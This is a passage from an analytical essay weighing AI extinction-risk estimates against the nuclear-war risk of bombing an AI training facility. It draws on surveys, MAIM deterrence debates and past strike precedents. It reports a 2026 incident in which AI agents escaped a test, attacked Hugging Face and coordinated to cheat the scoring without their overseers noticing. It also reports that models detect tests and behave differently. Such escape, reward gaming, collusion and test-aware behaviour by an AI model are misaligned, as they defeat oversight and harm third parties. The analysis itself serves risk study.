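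The institute now questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Other recent questions concern harms short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the chance that two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25 percent if AI advances rapidly. Researchers can check forecasts like this as their dates arrive, which will eventually give the panel a track record, but accurate forecasts about democracy would still be weak evidence that its forecasts about extinction are accurate.

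### Individual estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known personal estimate in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that AI with the wrong aims causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, against 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He counts both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. His figure for AI allows for the efforts people will probably make to reduce the danger, so it is lower than it would be if they took no precautions.

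Several people in the AI industry estimated the risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He considers the risk from present models low, so his estimate is almost entirely about systems that don't exist yet (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

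Ord and Hubinger both say 10 percent, but Ord's figure covers a century and Hubinger's covers a decade. Spread evenly, Ord's estimate is about 1 percent per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's. If Hubinger's rate continued until 2100, the total would be over 50 percent. Neither man thinks the danger is spread evenly, so these conversions only illustrate how much the time period matters.

Some estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who set no time limit, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it is a forecast for a world without a ban. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano,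 a prominent safety researcher, warning of "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. He may mean 2 percent or 30 percent, which would lead to very different decisions about a strike.

Irving spoke in a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, filmed with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also interviewed, put the chance of extinction at no less than 10 percent, which he thought absurdly high. These employees understand the systems better than most survey respondents do, but Palisade found them through its own contacts. It admits they are unrepresentative, with too many from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People often join a safety team because they already think the danger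 is large.

Some alarming figures on AI risk include outcomes far less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A bad year of cyberattacks could cost that much without killing anyone, so these percentages are unsuitable for comparison with nuclear war.

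### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think that estimates like 10 percent are much too low if superintelligence is built with present methods. Part of their argument is that training can produce aims the developers didn't want, and it is easy to accept that this is possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs three further claims to get from that possibility to near-certain catastrophe.

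Yudkowsky and Soares argue first that a trained AI's aims will almost surely be wrong. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans came to use contraception, and they came to love sweet food and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Nobody who knew only the rule of selection could have predicted either outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to end up with similarly strange preferences. Very few possible preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of flourishing people, so an AI is extremely unlikely to end up with one of those by accident.

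They also claim that developers won't be able to test their methods usefully in advance. Developers can try them on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough, and that difference is the one that matters. Engineers have the same problem with space probes, which they can't retrieve for repair. Probes fail quite often, even though engineers understand them far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

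Finally, they think one can be confident about the result without knowing how it will happen. Someone playing chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. This is their answer to critics who ask for a detailed account of how everyone would die.

The first two claims are the most doubtful. Natural selection could not inspect and correct its products, whereas developers can examine a model's behaviour thousands of times during training and change the reward. Present models also do broadly what people want, most of the time. Whether that will last depends on how abruptly AI becomes able to escape correction. If the change is gradual, developers will see milder failures first and can learn from them, but if it takes weeks, they may not. Soares, quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, called extinction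 "the most likely outcome", which could mean a probability well below 95 percent.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, reached a much lower figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by breaking the argument into steps and multiplying. He gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% |
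| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some dangerous systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Setting the last four to 95 percent each, roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares would, raises the result to 42 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether anyone builds such a system by 2070. Yudkowsky has long complained that this method drives estimates down, because people hesitate to give any single step a probability near 1, and six moderate probabilities multiply to a small one. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show which of Carlsmith's numbers is wrong. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more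 than 10 percent.

### The case for a very low number

The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain is much weaker if AI never far surpasses people, or takes many decades to do so. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a rapid take-off in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). The hypothesis is that once AI can improve AI, each improvement will make the next one easier, and the process will accelerate until machines are vastly more intelligent than we are.

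Thorstad thinks that good ideas generally get harder to find. The density of transistors on chips kept doubling for decades, but by one well-known estimate this came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points out that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, such as building factories or running experiments, and that physical limits constrain hardware. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in ability. Chess programs, for instance, gained rating points at a roughly constant rate while the computers running them became thousands of times faster.

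The best reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers. Progress would still accelerate if the number of AI researchers grew faster than ideas got harder to find, but nobody yet knows whether it will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the important part that AI coding agents already play in AI engineering as evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible, though it describes Thorstad's paper as one of the strongest on the other side. A catastrophe could also happen without an explosion, if people gradually handed over power to AI systems until they were unable to take it back.

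Other sceptics doubt that software could kill everybody. Eric Xing, a biologist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that making a lethal virus requires getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of many steps right, and that an attempt would probably fail. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards on them, but warned that this could change if governments built AI into launch decisions. These are good reasons to think present systems can't exterminate us. They are weaker evidence about systems that are better at biology than experts like Xing, and they aren't evidence against a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

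Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that nobody can test the doomsday claim. That is as much a reason to distrust a confident estimate of 0.1 percent as one of 95 percent. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. Her view implies a probability of AI catastrophe this century between about 1 and 50 percent, a range too wide to be much help to a government deciding whether to launch an attack.

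### What the events of 2026 add

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

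The incident is evidence that agents will break rules in pursuit of a reward, that they can cooperate in doing so, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. Rendall and colleagues add that the newest systems can often detect when developers are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety. But the agents were pursuing a better score, and people discovered and stopped them. The incident doesn't show what goals a far more capable system would pursue, or whether anyone could stop it.

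Suppose such an incident is twice as likely in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe as in one where it isn't. After seeing one, someone who thought catastrophe was 10 percent likely should raise that estimate to about 18 percent, and someone who began at 0.4 percent should move to 0.8 percent. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than twenty.

Developers' danger ratings describe what a model can do in one field, not the probability that it will escape control. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that its new models had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company could truthfully rate a model as critical while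 thinking its chance of causing extinction negligible. Still, the ratings show that capabilities people once discussed as future dangers now exist, which makes it more plausible that a training run a few times larger would be dangerous in a new way.

### From this century to this training run

Suppose a government accepts the survey median of a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe and applies it to this century. If developers carried out 100 equally dangerous large training runs in that time, each would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk. With a loss ratio of 1.6, stopping one run would justify less than 0.2 points of added war risk, even if a strike removed all of that run's danger.

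The danger surely isn't spread equally, though. Many runs have finished already, including the one that produced Astra, and we are still here. Another run of the same size with the same methods would probably be about as harmless. The risk sits with runs that go beyond everything before them, and it is easiest to estimate in two steps:

risk from a run = chance that it crosses the danger threshold × chance of catastrophe if it does.

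The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a system could escape human control if its aims were wrong. Nobody knows where it lies. Suppose someone is sure that it lies within the next 100,000-fold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms), and thinks each of the five tenfold steps is equally likely to contain it. They should then give a run ten times larger than any earlier one a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and a run twice as large a 6 percent chance.

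The first training run past the threshold may carry most of this century's danger from AI, because the risk depends nearly entirely on whether developers' methods for controlling AI work on such systems. If the methods don't work, they will fail on the first system, and no later run will matter. If they do work, the first system will demonstrate it, and later systems built in the same way should be much safer.

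Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, arguing in *Against racing to AGI* that the risks are spread over time and can arise long after the first AGI, which might not be misaligned enough to cause a disaster. If each of ten successive systems independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40 percent, and the first system would account for only 5 points of that. The paper also lists dangers that don't come from any particular training run, such as a slow transfer of power from people to machines, and war over AI itself. The survey question covers all of these risks, so some of its 10 percent estimate would remain even if every forbidden run were stopped.

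The risk depends on the developer as well as the training run. A developer breaking a treaty has to hide, would probably hurry, and can't invite outside inspectors, so the chance of catastrophe is likely to be higher than for the same run under public scrutiny. But a cautious treaty would set its limit well below the danger threshold, so a country could break the ban with a run smaller than ones that others had already completed safely.

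The probabilities below are invented, but each row fits one of the views described above.

| View and size of run | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance of catastrophe if it crosses | Risk from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty, ten times the largest earlier run | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Middling, ten times the largest earlier run | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Sceptical, ten times the largest earlier run | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
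| Near-certainty, half the largest earlier run | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |

The middling row gives the 1 percentage point assumed in the earlier examples, provided a strike would remove all of the run's risk. It sets the chance of crossing at 10 percent because respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042, so in their view a run in the next year or two is probably not the decisive one.

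Estimates for the same large run differ by a factor of almost 500. Yet someone who shares Yudkowsky's view should fear the small run in the last row less than someone with a middling view fears the large one. A government would therefore need to know how much computation the run was using and how good its algorithms were, both of which are much harder to learn from a satellite than the building's location.

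## How much would a strike reduce the danger?

A strike can remove only the danger that would have come from the facility it hits. Some of that danger will return, because a country that loses a data centre still has its researchers, their methods and probably copies of its models. The risk reduction is therefore a product of four numbers:

risk reduction = chance of AI catastrophe × share of it due to the facility × chance that the attack stops the run × fraction of the danger removed for good.

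The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If one facility accounts for 30 percent of that danger, an attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the run, and a quarter of the danger it stops never comes back, then a strike would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. With a loss ratio of 1.6, this would justify a little under 1 percentage point of added war risk. The earlier examples assumed a reduction of 1 point, so they were slightly too favourable to the strike.

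The 10 percent figure comes from a survey, and the other three are guesses. The one-quarter figure is the hardest to guess well, because it depends on what many people do in the years after the attack.

### The facility's share of the danger

If the run accounts for 30 percent of the danger, it accounts for 3 percentage points of risk, three times the last section's middle estimate for a run ten times larger than any before it. A share that large is plausible if every other country is obeying a ban, because only the violator would be approaching the danger threshold. Without a ban, several companies in at least two countries would be approaching it at the same time. If six projects were equally likely to cross it first, each would account for at most 17 percent of the danger, and some of the other five might belong to the attacker.

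A strike would remove almost none of the danger if the facility is harmless. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, and the two uses can look much alike from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (an essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits) warns that a government may miss a real advance or mistake ordinary activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Secrecy makes both errors more likely. In a scenario in *Against racing to AGI*, a country has begun to hide its best projects, and its opponent guesses which data centre holds the dangerous run and considers firing missiles at the wrong one.

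Governments have made similar mistakes about factories. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials said was producing an ingredient of nerve gas. Much of their evidence was later discredited, and the plant certainly produced medicines.

If the intelligence has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected risk reduction falls from 0.6 points to 0.42. It probably falls further, because a country that obeyed the ban and lost a data centre anyway has little reason to keep obeying. If that country leaves the agreement and trains in secret, adding 0.5 points of AI risk, the expected reduction is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27 points, less than half the original figure. On these numbers, the strike makes an AI catastrophe more likely if the chance that the intelligence is right is below about 45 percent.

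### Whether an attack stops the run

Destroying a data centre ends the computation inside it, but the run may continue somewhere else. Developers save copies of a partly trained model so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of work. A country with a copy elsewhere needs only enough connected chips to resume training from it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that interfering with the training itself has a similar weakness, because developers watch a model's performance closely and would probably notice the damage and go back to the last good copy.

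Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a country could move its training to other facilities, rebuild the ones it lost, or put a military project underground. They also expect developers to get better at splitting a run across sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the leading projects are currently very exposed. Their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and powerful states could cut off their supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that protected itself against all this would spend time and money that its competitors were spending on better models.

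How much a strike would reduce the danger depends heavily on how much other computing the country has. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats an objection he first made with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to stopping a whole national industry by force. Enforcing a ban with a strike could be easier if inspectors were already watching the country's other large data centres and would notice when the run moved to one of them. The 80 percent estimate suits that situation but is much too high for a country with plenty of uninspected spare chips.

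The best recent evidence about physical damage comes from Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in early March 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to put out the fires did further damage.

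Amazon groups its data centres into zones that can take over from one another. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that the attacks badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and that the third had trouble handling the extra traffic. Banking apps and company systems in the region went down, but there was little effect elsewhere, and Amazon told its customers to move to other regions.

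Recovery has been slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the attacks, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its Bahrain region is also effectively offline. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* adds that the company is still working on the other two Emirati zones and will update its Bahraini customers in early 2027.

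So a few drones can put a data centre out of use for longer than a typical training run lasts. But Amazon's experience is a poor guide to how quickly a government would recover. The company had little reason to hurry back into a war zone when its customers could use sites elsewhere, while a state that thought its survival depended on AI might do almost anything to rebuild. Amazon's customers also lost only data they hadn't copied elsewhere, and a careful developer would store copies of its model in several places.

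Other differences suggest that an AI developer would recover more slowly. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that AI data centres are usually far larger, and so easier to target, than the sites Iran hit, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion because of the chips. A country that could not buy replacement chips might need years to recover. A training run is also harder to move than a banking app because it needs thousands of closely connected chips.

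BolNews cites a Reuters report that officials in the Emirates may scatter a planned AI campus across the country, build parts of it underground and defend it with drone and missile interceptors. A country that had lost a data centre to a preventive strike would probably do the same, making a second strike less likely to succeed.

### Delays from past attacks on weapons programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for judging how much of the danger a strike would permanently remove. Supporters of Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor think it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb in the 1980s. Sceptics reply that the raid did little to delay an Iraqi bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors were watching the reactor and it was badly suited to making plutonium in secret.

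The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq's nuclear programme through documents and interviews with people who had worked in it. She concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. American planners knew of two nuclear sites when they began bombing, and inspectors eventually found about twenty.

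Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, which American intelligence later described as a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied this, cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never tried to build another. It had depended on foreign expertise, and by 2011 it was in a civil war.

Experts still disagree about what the attacks on Iran achieved. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the country's main nuclear sites, and President Trump declared that the enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium for use in reactors or bombs, were obliterated. These were some of the estimates of the time lost:

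| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| US Department of Defense, in July | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Iran could restart a few centrifuges long before it could rebuild a whole industry. Inspectors also lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been under the rubble or in a new hiding place. Enriched uranium is a fair parallel to a saved model, because most of the work has already been done and the result is easy to move. Eight months after the bombing, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so whatever time the bombing gained did not lead to a settlement.

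In 2025, before the second war, Hendrycks and Khoja compared their deterrence scheme to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". An attacker that can only delay a programme has to keep attacking it, and each attack adds to the risk of war. If a strike gains one year and adds 1 percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, holding a country back for ten years adds nearly 10 points.

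A country capable of training the most advanced AI has its own experts and industry, which makes it more like Iraq or Iran than like Syria. It also benefits from other people's progress. In the RAND economic model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), the cost of reproducing an AI capability keeps falling after somebody first demonstrates it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Nuclear programmes benefit much less from such progress.

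Better algorithms can greatly shorten the delay from a strike. If they cut the computation needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a country that needs two years to replace its chips at a steady rate could train the same model after about ten months, with only 40 percent of its old computing power. The strike would then delay that model by ten months rather than two years. *Against racing to AGI* concludes more broadly that attacks on data centres could slow AI but probably couldn't halt it permanently, since developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's models without big data centres. A ban that also slowed research on algorithms would lengthen the delay.

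### What a year gained is worth

Delaying extinction has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. People alive now have roughly forty years left on average, so delaying extinction by one year gives them about a fortieth of the benefit of preventing it. Any further value depends on how people use the year.

Safety researchers could look for better ways to detect and correct unwanted aims in AI systems. It is uncertain how much they would achieve, because many of them want to study the most capable models and use them as research assistants, and a halt to training would leave them without newer ones. *Against racing to AGI* lists this concern among the common arguments for racing.

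Diplomats could use the time to bring the country into the agreement and get inspectors into its data centres. That would be worth far more than the original delay, but the bombing would make it harder. Governments could also prepare for dangerous uses of AI. Sytsma recommends safeguards against specific harms, especially controls on the scarce things needed to turn an AI capability into a weapon. To make a virus, for example, someone needs laboratory materials as well as instructions. Such controls would help against terrorists, but much less against a superintelligence that could find a way around them.

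An attacker that kept training its own models would lose much of this benefit.

If a year of safety work would lower the chance that a system past the danger threshold causes a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9, a one-year delay removes a tenth of the danger. Yudkowsky thought that the work could easily take thirty years. If progress is steady, one year removes about 3 percent of the danger. Someone who accepts this and puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent would estimate that a strike reduces the risk by 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.03, or about 0.7 points. That is barely more than the 0.6 points in the original example, though this person thinks catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely. For people with Yudkowsky's views, a strike makes sense mainly as a way of keeping a ban in force for decades.

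The original example assumed that a successful strike removes a quarter of the danger for good. One way to arrive at that figure is to list what might happen after the strike, with a probability for each:

| After the run stops | Probability | Danger removed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country gives up permanently | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| It resumes later, but others have used the delay well | 40% | 25% | 10% |
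| It resumes later and nothing else has changed | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| It resumes in secret and in a hurry | 10% | −50% | −5% |
| Total | 100% | | 25% |

Secret resumption has a negative value because secrecy and haste make a training run more dangerous. Iraq after 1981 is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If the chance that the country gives up is 5 percent and the chance that it resumes in secret is 25 percent, the total falls to 2.5 percent. The risk reduction is then 0.06 points, and the break-even war risk is about one chance in a thousand. If the chance of secret resumption is 35 percent and the chance of a resumption that changes nothing is 20 percent, the total is below zero, which means the strike increases the danger.

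### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

People who argue about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction disagree less about delay than they appear to. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that the strategy could hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but couldn't guarantee its failure. They disagree about whether delay is enough to deter a rival.

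Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. If success would bring lasting control of the world, the prospect of a year's delay won't deter a determined government. The attacker would then have to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which is much more likely to lead to war. In two series of scenario exercises about an AI race that Abecassis mentions, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen even physical attacks halt development. He admits that this is weak evidence. The sample is small, and a game can only reflect what its players and designers believe about sabotage.

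Rehman and his RAND colleagues make a simpler objection. A country loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or is attacked for defying it, so it loses nothing more by defiance, which might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant country must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. It also makes its intentions plain if it refuses talks and inspections while fortifying its data centres. These are fair points, but neither gives a confident government much reason to stop. Mazarr adds that whichever side reached superintelligence before an attack came could use it to prevent the attack.

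Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument, which applies even if a rival's training run goes ahead. Governments could tie their threats to particularly dangerous methods, above all handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. A rival might then choose slower, safer methods, which would make its run less likely to end in catastrophe. A ban based on a fixed limit on computing power does this less well because it applies equally to careful and reckless runs of the same size.

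Delaney notes that a country could continue training in underground data centres or across many sites. But he adds that computing is now very concentrated, and that moving it out of reach would take long enough for rivals to catch up. The effect of an attack therefore probably shrinks over time, and policy may speed this up. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, in line with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to build resilience. China can follow the same advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, so that each side's projects stay vulnerable. Governments seem unlikely to leave their most valuable industry exposed to their main rival for the sake of stability, unless a treaty required both sides to do so.

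Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a country begins to make advanced chips or gather large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can see these activities more easily than a change in a model's abilities, and attacking at that stage would cause a longer delay because the country would have less to rebuild from. But the attacking government would know far less about what the country meant to do with the chips, so it would be more likely to destroy a facility that was never going to be dangerous.

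## How likely is a strike to lead to nuclear war?

Several examples above assumed that a strike on a data centre adds 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. Nobody can check that number against experience, because no country has yet bombed an AI training site in a nuclear-armed state. The evidence must come from other kinds of attacks on such states, strikes that leaders considered but abandoned, war games, and governments' statements about when they would use nuclear weapons. This evidence is consistent with an added risk of anywhere from about 1 to 20 percentage points.

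### How a conventional strike could turn nuclear

The country that was struck could retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons, but it would gain little. Its data centre would still be in ruins, and the attacker or one of its allies would probably fire back. Immediate nuclear retaliation makes more sense for a country that cannot hit back effectively in any other way, or one that expects many more strikes and hopes that a single nuclear explosion will frighten the attacker into stopping. Pakistan built short-range nuclear weapons largely because it feared India's bigger army. The United States and China, the countries most able to train advanced AI, have strong conventional forces and could respond in many other ways.

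The fighting is more likely to escalate in steps. The country that lost a data centre would bomb one of the attacker's, or the airfield the bombers came from, and the attacker would retaliate. Each government would hope that one more strike would end the fighting, and neither would want its citizens to see it give in. Eventually one side would start to lose the conventional war, and a government that expects to fall if it loses may gamble on using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack does less damage to everyone else. That would reduce the pressure to retaliate, though it might also make an attack easier to order.

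A strike could also make a government fear that it will soon lose its nuclear weapons, which would give it a reason to use them while it can. An air force attacking deep inside a defended country may want to disable radars and communications, and some of these may also warn of nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear units. Strategists call this overlap entanglement. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of American, Chinese and Russian nuclear forces, lists the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear ones among three areas where military AI could create danger.

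Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could create this fear before anyone attacks. A government might believe that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence without gaps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. But an unfounded fear can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

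The last danger is that a country mistakes something harmless for a nuclear attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and thought it might be an American missile. Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. He waited, and the rocket came down far from Russia. Relations with Washington were good and there was no other sign of an attack. Officers who saw what looked like a missile an hour after real ones had destroyed a data centre would have much less reason to look for an innocent explanation.

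Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can reduce this risk by making their readiness to sabotage AI projects common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger attack. A specific warning just before a strike would reduce the risk further, but it would also make the strike less useful by giving the other country time to move copies of its model elsewhere and put its nuclear forces on alert.

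### Attacks that nuclear-armed states have absorbed

Countries have attacked the territory or forces of nuclear-armed states many times. These are ten of the clearest cases, and none led to nuclear use. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but nearly all specialists believe it had them by 1973.

| Year | Attack | What helped to limit the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | China attacks American forces in Korea | Washington wanted to keep the war inside Korea |
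| 1969 | China ambushes Soviet border troops, and clashes continue for months | The two governments opened talks |
| 1973 | Egypt and Syria attack Israeli forces in Sinai and the Golan Heights | Israel recovered with conventional forces |
| 1982 | Argentina invades the Falkland Islands, a British territory | Britain won with conventional forces |
| 1991 | Iraq fires about 40 missiles at Israel | Few Israelis died, and Washington pressed Israel not to reply |
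| 1999 | Pakistani troops seize posts in Indian-held Kashmir | India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line |
| 2019 | India bombs a site inside Pakistan | Pakistan's reply did little damage, and it returned a captured pilot |
| 2022 onwards | Ukraine strikes targets inside Russia | Russia could absorb the damage |
| 2024 | Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel | Israel and its allies shot most of them down |
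| 2025 | India fires missiles at Pakistan | A ceasefire after four days |

The attacks on Russia are probably the most reassuring. Under its published 2020 doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on sites its nuclear forces need to retaliate. Ukrainian drones nevertheless struck an early-warning radar in May 2024, and a year later they destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear bombers. Russia responded with more conventional missiles. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the drones were preparing the way for a nuclear attack, a possibility it would have to consider if they were American.

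In 1969 the Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons, though China had very few. After fighting on their border, Soviet diplomats sounded out other governments about how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. In October most Chinese leaders left Beijing, fearing that Moscow would use the arrival of its negotiators as cover for a surprise attack. No attack came, but within months a dispute over a small river island had led one side to discuss attacking the other's nuclear weapons.

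The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest precedent for a strike on a data centre, because a nuclear-armed country deliberately carried out a limited attack on another's soil and told the world it was limited. India said it had hit only militant sites, not military ones. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and Pakistan's army said that the body that controls its nuclear weapons would meet. Pakistan's defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day, after American officials had spoken to both sides.

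Ten attacks without nuclear use don't show that the probability is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, which gives (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8 percent. The true probability could be higher. If each attack had a 26 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, ten in a row would pass without it about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so 26 percent is a 95 percent upper bound.

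These figures depend heavily on how we count attacks. Ukraine's hundreds of strikes on Russia count as one case here. If a wider search found thirty separate attacks, Laplace's rule would give 3 percent and the upper bound would fall to about 10 percent. The rule also starts by treating nuclear use as likely as not, and adds one imaginary case of each outcome. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, adds half a case of each and gives 4.5 percent for the same ten attacks.

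The cases behind the zero also differed greatly in how likely nuclear use was. Britain was never likely to use nuclear weapons over the Falklands, but in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies reportedly thought there was about an even chance that Russia would use one if its army in southern Ukraine collapsed. The army withdrew in good order, so that estimate was never tested.

### Cuba and the Chinese bomb

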